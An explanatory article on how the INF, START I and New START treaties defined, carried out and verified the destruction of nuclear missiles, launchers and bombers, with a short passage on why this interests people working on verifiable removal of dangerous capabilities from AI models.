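# How missiles and bombers were destroyed under the INF and START treaties, and whether AI capabilities could be removed as verifiably

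## What did the INF and START treaties set out to destroy?

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty) of 1987, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of 1991 and New START of 2010 were agreements between Washington and Moscow to reduce the missiles, launchers and bombers that deliver nuclear weapons. The INF Treaty banned a class of missile, and the two START treaties limited how many long-range weapons each country could keep. All three treaties, which have since ended, included written procedures for taking weapons out of service and ways for the other country to confirm the work. Some procedures even specified where a truck chassis had to be cut.

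| Treaty | Signed | In force | Ended | Weapons covered | Limit for each country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF | 8 December 1987 | 1 June 1988 | 2 August 2019 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | None allowed |
| START I | 31 July 1991 | 5 December 1994 | 5 December 2009 | Long-range land-based and submarine-launched missiles, heavy bombers | 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers, 6,000 warheads |
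| New START | 8 April 2010 | 5 February 2011 | 5 February 2026 | As in START I | 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers in all, 1,550 deployed warheads |

### A ban on one class of missile

The INF Treaty originated in the Soviet Union's deployment, beginning in 1977, of the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that threatened American allies in Europe and Asia. According to the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message from the President of the United States* (1988), NATO responded in December 1979 by deciding to station American Pershing II and cruise missiles in Western Europe while the United States negotiated for a lower and equal level on both sides. In November 1981 the United States proposed the "zero option", under which neither country would have any such missiles. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, when the American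 missiles began to arrive, and the Soviet Union did not accept the zero option until July 1987.

The INF treaty (Reagan Library, 1987) split the banned missiles into two classes. Each country had three years to destroy its intermediate-range missiles, which could fly more than 1,000 and up to 5,500 kilometres, and 18 months to destroy its shorter-range missiles, which could fly between 500 and 1,000 kilometres. The ban covered the American Pershing II, Pershing IA and BGM-109G cruise missile, and the Soviet SS-20, SS-4, SS-5, SS-12 and SS-23. The countries also had six months to destroy two types they had tested but never deployed, the American Pershing IB and the Soviet SSC-X-4.

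The ban applied worldwide. Moscow had wanted to confine it to Europe, but Washington objected that the Soviet missiles were too easy to move. The ban covered only ground-launched missiles, so cruise missiles of the same range on ships, submarines or aircraft were unaffected, and it did not cover British or French weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had to destroy their existing missiles of the banned type and could not produce or flight-test any more. They destroyed nearly 2,700 by the middle of 1991. The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice. The United States did so in August 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied.

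### Ceilings on long-range forces

START I covered strategic weapons, meaning those that could strike the other country's homeland. These were intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which are land-based and fly more than 5,500 kilometres; submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs); and heavy bombers, which either had a range above 8,000 kilometres or carried long-range nuclear cruise missiles. The INF ban ended at the same 5,500 kilometres, so the two treaties left no gap in range for ground-launched ballistic missiles.

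START gave the United States and the Soviet Union seven years to come down to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers each, with interim ceilings of 2,100 after three years and 1,900 after five (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, Equipo Nizkor's online copy). Each country could also have no more than 6,000 warheads, with at most 4,900 on ballistic missiles and 1,100 on mobile ICBMs. Within those limits, each country decided which weapons to give up and could replace old ones with new ones. The one large exception was that the Soviet Union had to eliminate 154 silos for the SS-18, a heavy missile that particularly worried American planners.

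START I relied on agreed counting rules instead of a count of actual warheads. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) explains that the two countries counted launchers, assumed that each held a missile, and multiplied by a number of warheads agreed for that type of missile. The result could be far from the actual number. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads though it could carry up to twenty, and a bomber not equipped for them counted as one even if it had room for sixteen or more bombs and short-range missiles.

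New START kept the general scheme but simplified it. Each country could have up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and up to 800 launchers and bombers in total, whether deployed or not. The treaty also limited each country to 1,550 warheads, counting those actually on deployed missiles plus one for each deployed nuclear bomber. Both countries met these limits by the deadline of 5 February 2018, and in early 2021 they extended the treaty for five years, the only extension it allowed.

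Inspections under New START stopped by mutual agreement during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia then refused to resume them. *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nuclear-security organisation, records that Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023 while promising to stay within the central limits. American officials detected no breakout from those limits, but without inspections they could not confirm that Russia was keeping to the warhead ceiling. The treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that for the first time since 1972, no treaty caps the two countries' strategic nuclear weapons.

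Formal negotiations on a successor treaty have not begun. Putin had offered to observe the limits for one more year, without verification, but Donald Trump turned the offer down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). On 19 November 2026 the presidents of the United States, Russia and China discussed nuclear weapons in a three-way meeting for the first time, in Shenzhen, but promised only "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks".

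### When a weapon stops counting

The INF Treaty was a ban, so a single missile left over anywhere after the deadline was a violation. START I set a ceiling that allowed each country hundreds of missiles, so an observer who saw one on a base had to compare it with a running total to know whether it was a violation. Both treaties required the countries to agree first on when a weapon counted as gone, because a country that gives up a missile wants credit for it, and its rival will not grant credit for a missile that has only been moved into a shed.

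The treaties stopped counting a weapon only when it had been eliminated, meaning destroyed by the agreed procedure. Under the INF Treaty, an item was eliminated only once its owner had completed the prescribed steps and notified the other country. START I likewise counted launchers and bombers until their owner had carried out the procedure for that type. The United States took its Peacekeeper missiles out of 50 silos by 2005 and Minuteman III missiles out of another 50 by 2008, but it did not blow up or dig out the silos. The Congressional Research Service points out that START I therefore kept counting all 100 empty silos as if each held an armed missile.

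The alternative to elimination is conversion, in which the owner alters a weapon so that it can no longer do the job the treaty limits, and keeps it for other uses. To convert a nuclear bomber into a conventional one under START I, for example, a country had to modify the weapons bays, and remove or modify the external attachment points, so that neither could carry nuclear arms. The aircraft stayed mostly intact and could keep flying.

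### The parts of a weapon

The treaties required countries to destroy delivery vehicles, the missiles and bombers that carry nuclear warheads, but not the warheads themselves. The INF Treaty's protocol on elimination allowed each country to remove the nuclear device and the guidance elements before a missile reached the destruction site, so the warheads were not destroyed with the missile.

A launcher is the equipment that holds a missile, prepares it for firing and fires it. It may be a silo in the ground, a heavy vehicle or railcar that raises the missile upright, or a tube in a submarine. START I counted launchers because they are large and hard to move in secret (the mobile ones less so), and because a missile is of limited use without one.

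Some missiles also have a launch canister, a sealed tube in which crews store, transport and fire them. A full canister looks like an empty one from outside, which makes the missiles hard to count. For missiles not kept in separate stages, the INF Treaty therefore counted any canister of the type used for an intermediate-range ballistic missile as a complete missile, unless its owner could prove to the other side's satisfaction that no such missile was inside.

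An assembly joint is a place where the manufacturer designed two parts to fit together. Mechanics can reassemble a machine that has been taken apart at its joints, so dismantling alone would have been a poor guarantee that a weapon stayed out of use. The treaties therefore required most cuts to be made elsewhere. Under the INF Treaty, the chassis of a Pershing II launcher had to be cut into two roughly equal pieces at a point that was not an assembly joint. START I required a bomber's tail to be cut off "at a location obviously not an assembly joint". The term is not among the 124 defined in a START I annex, so the negotiators seem to have thought that any engineer would recognize an assembly joint.

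### Two ways of checking, and two kinds of display

National technical means are a country's own methods of watching another from outside its territory. When the White House presented the INF Treaty to the Senate, it gave reconnaissance satellites as its example. The term also includes intercepting signals from missile tests. Each country promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or hide things in ways that would defeat it, with exceptions for normal practices such as sheltering missiles from the weather.

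An on-site inspection is a visit by the other side's inspectors under treaty rules, including rules on what they may look at and measure. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors checked the initial stocks, watched missiles and launchers being destroyed, and kept a permanent post outside one factory in each country, at Votkinsk in the Soviet Union and at Magna in Utah.

Satellites pass over a site only at certain times, and clouds can block their view, so they could miss wreckage that was cleared away the same day. The treaties therefore often required the remains to lie in the open for a set period. Under START I, a destroyed silo had to stay open for 90 days after the work ended, and then the owner could fill the hole with earth. The same period applied to the pieces of a bomber, unless inspectors confirmed the elimination sooner. Under the INF Treaty, the broken foundations of a missile shelter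 had to stay visible for six months or until an inspection.

"Static display" is the treaties' term for keeping a disabled weapon as an exhibit, for instance in a museum. The weapon stays more or less whole for as long as its owner likes, unlike the wreckage shown to satellites during a display period, which is already in pieces and can be scrapped when the period ends. The INF Treaty let each country keep up to 15 missiles, 15 canisters and 15 launchers as exhibits, provided that it removed the propellant and made the erecting mechanism inoperable. The other side then had 60 days to inspect them. START I allowed 20 each of missiles, launchers, canisters and bombers, and an owner that later took one off exhibition had to destroy it by the usual procedure.

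### The declared inventory

Each treaty relied on a declaration of stocks, because destroying 100 missiles means little to a rival who does not know how many there were. In the INF Treaty's Memorandum of Understanding, both countries listed every treaty-covered missile, launcher and piece of associated equipment they had on 1 November 1987, and where it was. They also supplied site diagrams and photographs.

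Each country updated its figures on the list within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force, and inspectors had until the ninetieth day to visit the declared sites and compare the numbers with what they found. After that, each country had to report every change. It announced a planned elimination at least 30 days ahead (ten days for a missile to be destroyed by launching) and reported the elimination within 48 hours of completing it. It also reported each movement of a missile or launcher between sites and reissued the whole data set every six months. Missiles lost in accidents or kept as museum pieces were recorded too. The number of missiles that should remain at any time was the declared stock minus the reported eliminations, and it had to reach zero by the deadline.

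START I also had a memorandum, but its count was more complicated because production continued. The running total was the opening declaration, plus new weapons, minus those eliminated, converted or used up in test flights. The treaty therefore had to define both when a new weapon started to count and when an old one stopped. An ICBM counted from the time it first left the factory. A silo counted once builders had finished digging and pouring concrete, or 12 months after digging began, whichever came first.

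An inventory of this kind makes an undeclared missile riskier to keep, although it cannot reveal that the missile exists. INF missiles and their launchers had to be at a listed site or in transit between listed sites, so one sighting anywhere else would have been evidence of a violation, even without a recount of the whole force.

### Why the treaties interest people who work on AI

Some people who work on AI safety want to remove dangerous capabilities from AI models, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to let outsiders confirm the removal. What a model does depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts repeatedly using examples or feedback. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge or a particular capability. Relearning is the return of what unlearning removed, after further training. The arms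 treaties are relevant here because two rivals agreed on what counted as eliminated and on how each could check the other.

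## How were intermediate-range missiles and their launchers destroyed?

The instructions for destroying INF weapons are in the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (1987), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on the same day as the treaty. The protocol covered each type of missile and each piece of its equipment separately, whereas earlier arms agreements had set a single procedure for a whole class of weapon. The White House pointed out this change to the Senate. The protocol gave separate instructions for the SS-20's missile, launch canister, launcher, missile transport vehicle and fixed launcher structure, but for the SS-5, a much older weapon, it listed only the missile.

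Both countries had already scrapped many missiles because of age or faults, as the newspaper article *How to destroy missiles* noted in January 1988, but never so many on so tight a schedule, or with a rival checking the work. The protocol's declared aims were to let each side establish the type and number of items destroyed, and to ensure that nobody could restore them for a banned use.

The protocol specified the result in detail but let the country that owned the equipment choose the tools. If a chassis had to end up in two pieces, the owner could choose how to cut it, as long as inspectors could watch. The owner also chose between burning and explosion where the protocol allowed either, and the two countries could agree on a different procedure that achieved the same result. They chose very different methods for similar missiles.

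### Destroying the missiles

The Pershings, the SS-20, the SS-12 and the SS-23 all ran on solid fuel. Each stage of such a missile is a thin-walled cylinder packed with propellant, which crews cannot drain as they would a liquid. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that the SS-20's two stages weighed 26.63 and 8.63 tonnes, most of it fuel, and that extracting the fuel would have been complicated and dangerous (translated in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Arms Control*, 1988).

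For these missiles, the protocol therefore required the owner to blow up or burn the stages. The owner then had to burn, crush, flatten or blow up anything that survived, such as unburned fuel, a nozzle or a motor casing. Otherwise, burning a stage could have left a rocket casing that still looked usable.

One permitted way to burn a stage was static firing, in which a crew fastens the stage to a stand and ignites it so that the motor uses up its fuel. According to the White House, the United States had used this method most often. The Soviet Union could also blow up an SS-20 inside its launch canister, destroying both at once. If it burned the missile instead, it had to crush, flatten, halve or blow up the canister separately.

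The SS-4 and SS-5 ran on liquid fuel, which crews could drain, so the instructions for destroying them involved no fire or explosives. Soviet crews had to cut off the engine nozzles away from the assembly joints and cut each propellant tank and the instrument compartment into two roughly equal pieces. The remains were then sent to be melted down, according to a Soviet general quoted by the Foreign Broadcast Information Service. The separate propellant tanks kept at SS-4 launch sites only had to be removed from the sites.

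Cruise missiles are small pilotless aircraft. Crews had to destroy the American BGM-109G and the Soviet SSC-X-4 in the same way, by cutting the body lengthwise into two pieces and cutting off the wings and tail at points other than the assembly joints. A lengthwise cut leaves open troughs, which would be much harder to rejoin than the tubes left by a cut across the middle.

For most types, the owner also had to crush or flatten the front section. It could remove the nuclear device and guidance elements first. On the SS-20, the front section included the reentry vehicles, which protect the warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere. The Soviet Union could blow up the front sections of the SS-12 and SS-23 along with the rest of each missile. The White House noted that the SS-5's front end did not have to be crushed.

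The owner also had to destroy training missiles, although they were inert. It could crush them, flatten them, cut them in half or blow them up. It had to remove the same part of the chassis from training launchers as from real ones, presumably because an intact training launcher would have been hard to tell from a working one.

### Destroying the launchers

The SS-20's launcher was a self-propelled vehicle that carried the missile in its canister and raised it upright for firing. The protocol required Soviet crews to take the following steps:

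1. Remove the erector-launcher mechanism, which raised the missile, from the chassis.
2. Cut every component of that mechanism into two roughly equal pieces, away from the assembly joints.
3. Remove the equipment that supported the launch, including the instrument compartments on the outside of the vehicle.
4. Cut off the mountings that had held the erector, and the leveling supports, which kept the vehicle steady and level.
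5. Cut each leveling support into two roughly equal pieces, again away from the assembly joints.
6. Cut off at least 0.78 metres of the chassis behind the rear axle.

The last cut removed only a short section from a vehicle that carried a missile more than 16 metres long. A photograph in Harahan's official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, shows Soviet soldiers at Sarny, in Ukraine, cutting off the rear section of a launcher, which the caption identifies as the trunnion block. A trunnion is a pivot, so this was probably the part on which the erector turned. The section cut off had to be at least 1.10 metres long for the SS-12 launcher and 0.85 metres for the SS-23 launcher. For the SSC-X-4 launcher, the cut had to fall no more than 0.70 metres behind the rear axle.

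After all six steps, the Soviet Union still had a drivable heavy vehicle. TASS said the "disarmed" launchers could "still serve people", in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's translation. It reported that a crane manufacturer in Odessa planned to work with a West German company to build cranes on the old launchers, each able to lift 120 tonnes.

The Pershing II launcher could not be reused as a vehicle. American crews also had to remove the erector, cut its components in half and strip out the launch equipment, but they then had to cut the chassis into two roughly equal pieces. The United States cut up Pershing launchers at Hausen in West Germany and sold the scrap.

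The White House told the Senate that the United States had itself proposed cutting the chassis of its Pershing II and cruise missile launchers in half, and that the procedure for the SS-20 did not require this. The SS-20 launcher was therefore easier to restore, at least in principle, because its engine, wheels and most of its frame survived. Restoring it would still have required a new erector, new supports and mountings, a new rear end for the chassis, and a banned missile to put on it.

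The vehicles that transported SS-20s lost their loading machinery, their supports and the same 0.78 metres of chassis. The SS-4's transporter lost only the fittings that held the missile and helped to raise it. The SS-4 was fired from a separate stand, whose components Soviet crews had to cut in half.

### Burning and launching without testing

The United States planned to destroy its Pershings by firing their rocket motors on a stand, which is also how engineers test motors. A country burning hundreds of ageing motors could have measured each one's performance and applied what it learned to missiles that the treaty still allowed. The protocol therefore banned data-collecting instruments on any stage that a country burned. An inspector from the other side checked for instruments beforehand and watched the stage until the fire was out.

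Launching carried a greater risk of the same kind. Although the treaty banned flight tests, it let each country destroy up to 100 intermediate-range missiles by launching them, unarmed, during the first six months. It did not allow countries to destroy shorter-range missiles this way. The White House said the rules for these launches were meant to stop a country from using them as flight tests and gaining militarily useful data.

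Under these rules, the owner could launch missiles only from a declared elimination site and only into an existing impact area. Every stage had to ignite. The owner could not use the missile as a target for a missile interceptor, since that would have tested the interceptor. It could transmit or recover only the data it needed for range safety, and it had to send that data unencrypted. It had to launch the missiles one at a time, at least six hours apart. The protocol gives no reason for the interval, but the wait would have prevented a country from rehearsing a salvo.

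The Soviet Union destroyed 72 SS-20s by launching them from two eastern bases, Chita and Kansk. It launched the first two on 25 August 1988. According to a TASS report translated by the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, Soviet officers and American inspectors watched the launches near Chita together from a forest post two kilometres away, and applauded.

The United States destroyed none of its missiles by launching them. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie attributed this to cost and complexity in *The INF Treaty*, a talk he gave about a year into the treaty. Lajoie was the first director of the On-Site Inspection Agency, which the Pentagon had set up to carry out American inspections and escort Soviet inspectors. A Soviet officer had insisted to him that launching was the "natural" death of a missile.

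Lajoie also said that all 72 missiles launched on time and that the Soviet crews never needed their standby missiles. Both sides could see this even with instruments banned. The launches showed that the SS-20 was reliable and gave the crews practice, although the Soviet Union was giving up the missile anyway.

### Exhibits, accidents and bases

A country could also eliminate up to 15 missiles by putting them on static display. This limit applied to all types together and included training missiles. The Soviet Union kept 15 SS-20s as exhibits, and the United States kept eight cruise missiles and seven Pershing IIs.

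The owner had to empty and disable an exhibit but did not have to cut or crush it, so it stayed in much better condition than anything that left an elimination site. In exchange, the owner had to give the other side the name and coordinates of the display site. A solid-fuel missile without its fuel would also be hard to return to use, because the fuel has to be packed into the casing again. The exception was small, since it covered fifteen missiles and the countries had started with hundreds.

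The protocol also covered missiles and other items lost or destroyed by accident. The owner had 48 hours to report what it had lost, the circumstances and the "approximate or assumed location". The other side could then inspect the exact spot. This was probably the weakest of the permitted routes to elimination, since a country could report an accident that had never happened, and inspectors might find no wreckage at an assumed location. The report would still have given the other side specific claims to check.

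Buildings could not be moved to an elimination site, so the owner destroyed them where they stood. This rule applied to the shelters over Pershing II launch pads and the fixed structures for SS-20 launchers. Crews had to dismantle or demolish the building, remove it from its foundation, dig up or blow up the foundation, and leave the destroyed foundation in view for the display period. A June 1990 photograph in Harahan shows American inspectors and their Soviet escorts standing on the rubble of a launch pad at Zasimovichi, a former missile base.

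The base itself could stay in use. Lajoie pointed out that the Soviet Union could turn an SS-20 base into one for the SS-25, a long-range missile outside the treaty, as long as it notified the United States. One former missile base in Czechoslovakia was reportedly going to become a sanatorium.

### Totals and timetable

The two countries eliminated 2,692 missiles in three years, 846 of them American and 1,846 Soviet. The figures below come from Harahan, who was the inspection agency's historian.

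| Missile | Number eliminated | Main method | Main sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pershing II (US) | 234 | Fired on a stand, then crushed | Longhorn, Texas; Pueblo, Colorado |
| Pershing IA (US) | 169 | Fired on a stand, then crushed | Longhorn |
| BGM-109G (US) | 443 | Sawn up | Davis-Monthan, Arizona |
| SS-20 (USSR) | 654 | Blown up; 72 launched | Kapustin Yar; Chita and Kansk |
| SS-12 (USSR) | 718 | Blown up | Saryozek |
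| SS-23 (USSR) | 239 | Blown up | Saryozek |
| SS-4 (USSR) | 149 | Cut up | Lesnaya |
| SS-5 (USSR) | 6 | Cut up | Lesnaya |
| SSC-X-4 (USSR) | 80 | Cut up | Jelgava |

These totals differ slightly from the opening declarations. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* reports that the two countries had declared 859 American and 1,836 Soviet missiles as of November 1987, and that they later updated the data. Missiles were only part of what had to be destroyed. Lajoie put the number of Soviet items to be destroyed, including launchers, canisters and support structures, at about 6,000.

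The Soviet Union had more than twice as many missiles to destroy as the United States, so matching the Americans one for one would have left it with about a thousand when the Americans had none. Richter explains that the two countries agreed on equal results instead of equal numbers of missiles destroyed, with an interim ceiling to keep their forces balanced in the meantime. By the 29th month, neither country was allowed to keep more deployed intermediate-range launchers than were needed for missiles carrying 171 warheads in total. Each SS-20 carried three warheads and each Pershing II only one, so the Soviet Union could keep at most 57 SS-20 launchers deployed.

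Each country also had to withdraw its deployed intermediate-range missiles in complete military units, rather than picking out individual missiles to send for destruction. Once a unit set off, it had 25 days to complete the journey. Harahan writes that American work on these missiles therefore came in bursts, with quiet periods while the next units got ready.

The last missiles had to be destroyed 15 days before the three years were up, because of an arrangement with West Germany. The treaty did not cover West Germany's own Pershing IAs, but Chancellor Helmut Kohl had promised to dismantle them once the two superpowers had destroyed all their missiles. The reentry vehicles for the German missiles were American. The 15 days gave the United States time to bring them home and destroy them under the same protocol, without making West Germany a party to the treaty.

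### The American sites

The United States destroyed its first missiles on 8 September 1988 at the Longhorn Army Ammunition Plant in Marshall, Texas. Vice President George Bush, a team of Soviet inspectors and almost a hundred journalists watched as a crew bolted two Pershing IA stages to test stands and ignited them. According to Lajoie, the Army had decided that burning the motors was the safest and most efficient way to destroy them. After the fuel burned off, crews crushed the casings and buried them on Army land. Lajoie had told reporters in Moscow a few days earlier that the method was less spectacular than the Soviet explosions but just as effective.

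Longhorn destroyed all the Pershing IAs and some of the Pershing IIs, and the Pueblo Depot Activity in Colorado destroyed the other Pershing IIs. The last Pershing IA was destroyed on 6 July 1989, almost five months early, and the last Pershing II on 6 May 1991.

The Air Force destroyed its cruise missiles at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona, where the work was even simpler. Crews drained the fuel and sawed the missiles and their canisters in half. Each session ran around the clock for 48 hours, usually over a weekend, and the Soviet inspectors then went home until the next batch was ready. The base had held 17 sessions by the time it destroyed the last missile on 1 May 1991.

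The United States took its missiles home from Europe to avoid leaving its allies with a possible environmental problem. But it cut up Pershing II launchers at Hausen, because flying them across the Atlantic would have tied up large transport aircraft. It destroyed the last one there on 16 April 1991.

### The Soviet sites

The Soviet Union used eight sites and preferred explosives for its solid-fuel missiles. It blew up the first SS-20 on 22 July 1988 at Kapustin Yar, the range in southern Russia where it had tested the missile. TASS reported that a missile destroyed there that month, apparently the same one, had been taken apart at the request of American inspectors, who wanted to measure its stages. The crew then blew it up because it was dangerous to keep in pieces.

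Regular work at Kapustin Yar began on 28 August, when one explosion destroyed three missiles. The plan was then to destroy three batches of three missiles twice a month. According to dispatches translated by the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, each explosion had the force of about 90 tons of TNT. It left a crater 15 to 18 metres deep and about 45 metres across, and the remains of the missiles burned up in 35 seconds. Bulldozers then filled the hole for the next batch. Soviet engineers had experimented with how to place the missiles so that no remnants survived. The authorities had also set up 259 posts around the site to monitor pollution.

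The propellant probably supplied most of that force, since the stages of three SS-20s weighed about 106 tonnes, most of it fuel. The SS-12s, much smaller at nine tons each, also needed only a modest charge to set them off. Soviet officials expected to use up to two tons of dynamite on the first group at Saryozek in Kazakhstan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Begin Destroying Missiles as Inspectors Watch*. They blew up four SS-12s there on 1 August 1988.

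The Soviet Union destroyed its SS-12 and SS-23 missiles at Saryozek but sent their launchers to Stan'kovo in Byelorussia, far to the west. Richter attributes this to a treaty rule that required both countries to keep shorter-range missiles and launchers awaiting destruction at least 1,000 kilometres apart, so that nobody could reassemble them into working weapons. The Soviet Union had 18 months to destroy more than 900 of these missiles and finished about a month early. It destroyed the last SS-12 on 25 July 1989 and the last SS-23 on 27 October.

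Crews at Lesnaya, also in Byelorussia, began cutting up SS-4s on 8 August 1988 and destroyed the last SS-5 a year later. Harahan writes that the last SS-4 was destroyed on 22 May 1990, but his table of yearly totals shows all 149 gone by the middle of 1989. The Soviet Union destroyed its 80 SSC-X-4 cruise missiles at Jelgava in Latvia.

After that, only the SS-20 was left. On 12 May 1991 a crew at Kapustin Yar crushed two front sections and blew up the last two missiles. Soviet crews at Sarny finished cutting up the last SS-20 launchers and transporters on 28 May, a few days before the deadline.

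## What did inspectors do at an INF elimination?

Under the INF Treaty, neither country could destroy missiles, launchers or support equipment at an elimination site until the other country's inspectors had arrived. Lajoie's On-Site Inspection Agency supplied the American inspectors and escorts, and General Vladimir Medvedev's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center supplied the Soviet ones.

### Notice and travel

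At least 30 days before an elimination, the country that owned the missiles sent the other country the name and coordinates of the site, the number and type of items it planned to destroy, and the dates it expected to start and finish. Harahan writes that the start date became in effect the inspectors' arrival date, because work could not begin without them.

The other country then had to announce its team at least 72 hours before the team landed. According to the treaty's inspection protocol (Federation of American Scientists' online copy), this notice gave the expected arrival time, the site, the type of inspection, and the names of the inspectors and aircrew. The host already knew the names, since each country chose its inspectors from a list of up to 200 people that the other had reviewed.

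When inspectors came to check declared stocks, they named the site they wanted to see only after landing, so that the host had little time to move anything. An elimination required no surprise, because the owner chose the time and place and wanted the inspectors to see what happened.

American teams assembled near Frankfurt or Tokyo, where they collected their equipment and final instructions, and then flew to Moscow or to Ulan-Ude in Siberia. At the airport, Soviet escorts examined the equipment in front of the inspectors and could lock up anything unrelated to the inspection until the team left. Soviet inspectors arriving in the United States went through a similar check.

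Lieutenant Colonel Stephen Boyd of the US Air Force organized many of the Soviet visits. He worked in the agency's San Francisco office, first as deputy and then as commander, and took part in more than 50 inspections. In a 1989 interview in the Federation of American Scientists' *Eliminating the INF Missiles*, he said the month's notice sent his office "into high gear". About three quarters of his work was logistics. He had to find secure lodging, arrange meals and plan the team's movements for a visit he expected to last ten days. Early on, his office borrowed vehicles from Travis Air Force Base and promised to pay later.

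An elimination team could have up to 20 inspectors, twice the limit for most other inspections, and at least two had to speak the host's language. According to Lajoie, a typical American team had a lieutenant colonel or navy commander as its leader, usually with a civilian deputy who knew the Soviet Union. It also had two military linguists, technical specialists and intelligence analysts, and young officers and sergeants from the Pershing and cruise missile units that were shutting down because of the treaty. Lajoie thought the team leader mattered more than any of the experts.

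### Confirming what the missile was

The inspectors first checked the number and types of items to be destroyed against the notification. They then examined and measured each item to confirm that it was the right missile. Otherwise, a country could have destroyed an old or fake missile and kept the real one.

Inspectors could bring simple equipment, such as measuring devices, portable scales and radiation detectors. Before the first visits, Lajoie told reporters that Americans were about to turn up "with their tape measures and their scales" at sites that few Soviet citizens had ever seen, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Moscow Summit*. Inspectors could also bring cameras but could not use them. Instead, their escorts took pictures on request with an instant camera that produced two prints, one for each country. One person from each side signed every recorded measurement on the spot,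 which left little room to dispute it later.

Measurements were useful only if the inspectors knew what size the missile should be, and this led to a dispute over the SS-20. During the inspections of declared stocks in the summer of 1988, Soviet officials said that the SS-20 became so unstable outside its climate-controlled canister that crews never took it out, and that inspectors therefore could not have access to it. The Soviet side eventually gave way. Lajoie says that a crew removed a missile and separated its two stages, and that American inspectors measured and weighed the stages with their own instruments.

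Lajoie does not explain why the Soviet officials changed their minds. Their original claim may have been partly true, since TASS reported that keeping a dismantled SS-20 was dangerous.

After that, inspectors could check an SS-20 without removing it from its canister. When Lajoie took a team to Kapustin Yar in August 1988, the Soviet crew had opened both ends of the canister, and the inspectors measured the missile inside until they were satisfied that it was an SS-20. Lajoie had been an Army attaché in Moscow four years earlier, and he reflected that he would have been in serious trouble then if anyone had found him within 100 miles of the site.

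Soviet inspectors took similar care in Texas. A photograph in Harahan shows one reading the scales before a Pershing II elimination at Longhorn.

### Canisters that were 20 inches too short

Sometimes an item did not match its description. Boyd recalled that Soviet inspectors at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base noticed that the canisters of cruise missiles that had been deployed overseas were about 20 inches shorter than those in the photographs the United States had supplied with its declaration. Another time, the inspectors saw that some training missiles differed from others. One contained a fuel bladder, a flexible tank that crews used to practise fuelling and defuelling.

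Boyd inferred from the inspectors' questions that they suspected the United States had more models of the cruise missile than it had declared. This was a reasonable worry, because the count might also have left out any missiles of an undeclared model.

Under the protocol, inspectors who had a question could ask their escorts for an explanation, and the escorts had to provide one during the inspection. If a question about an object was still open, the host had to photograph the object. Any question the two sides could not settle on site went into the inspection report, with the explanation and the photographs.

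The inspectors at Davis-Monthan spent about an hour discussing the training missiles, and Boyd and the Air Force staff explained that crews used them for different kinds of training. In both cases, Boyd said, the inspectors noted in the report that some items differed from the declaration, but they accused nobody and did not record a "treaty ambiguity".

Boyd, an American escort, does not say why the canisters were shorter. But the episode shows that the inspectors compared the items with the declaration closely enough to notice a half-metre difference, and that they could record it without starting a diplomatic dispute. Such a note would also have helped the next team that found a short canister.

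### Watching, going back and signing

Once the inspectors had identified the items, they withdrew to a safe distance and watched the crew carry out the procedure. After an explosion, they returned to the site. Lajoie said his inspectors had to make sure nothing was left, even though the result was already obvious from far away. When crews cut up a missile or launcher, the inspectors could examine the pieces. A launch left no wreckage to examine, so they checked beforehand that the missile was the right type and watched until the launch was over.

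The inspectors could not give the crew orders, and the protocol barred them from interfering directly with work at the site. If they saw a departure from the agreed procedure, they could call their escorts' attention to "the need for strict compliance". They could also refuse to sign the report. Lajoie said his inspectors signed only when they were completely satisfied that the crew had done everything correctly.

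The leader of the inspection team and one of the escorts signed the report, and the host could add written comments. The two sides had four hours after the inspection to finish the paperwork at the site, and each country kept a copy. Lajoie's agency sent its findings to Washington, where other departments, not the inspectors, judged whether the other country was obeying the treaty as a whole.

The visit could be short. For the last Pershing II, 18 Soviet inspectors landed in Washington on Saturday, 4 May 1991, travelled to Texas with their escorts, and saw the final rocket motor destroyed on Monday. Maynard Glitman, who had led the American negotiators in Geneva, recalled being there too in an oral history interview, ADST's *The INF Treaty Part III Crossing the Finish Line* (2016).

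### The number of inspections

Harahan counts 129 American teams that watched eliminations in the Soviet Union over the three years, and 64 that escorted Soviet inspectors at eliminations in the United States and West Germany. On average, each American inspection team watched about 14 missiles being destroyed. Lajoie's count of some 6,000 Soviet items works out to about 46 items per team.

The On-Site Inspection Agency's later status report, *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994), gives higher figures of 137 American and 109 Soviet elimination inspections. It does not explain why they are higher, but the agency may have counted separately some inspections that one team carried out on a single trip.

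Destroying items in large batches kept the number of visits down. The Air Force destroyed 443 cruise missiles and 123 launchers in 17 weekend sessions at Davis-Monthan. That was about 33 items a session, so the Soviet inspectors saw one destroyed about every hour and a half, day and night.

### What the inspections cost

President Reagan ordered the creation of the On-Site Inspection Agency on 15 January 1988, and its first inspectors landed in Moscow on 1 July. In the months between, the agency recruited staff, set up offices on three continents and held practice inspections at 31 American missile facilities. One of its three deputy directors came from the FBI to handle counterintelligence, because any Soviet inspector on an American base might be a spy.

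Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci told the Senate that the agency would spend between $180 million and $200 million in its first fiscal year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Agency to Check Treaty Compliance*. His plan also made the agency responsible for destroying the American missiles, but the Army and Air Force eventually did that job. An early estimate in Harahan put the cost of inspections and escorts at over $120 million a year, with up to 400 staff.

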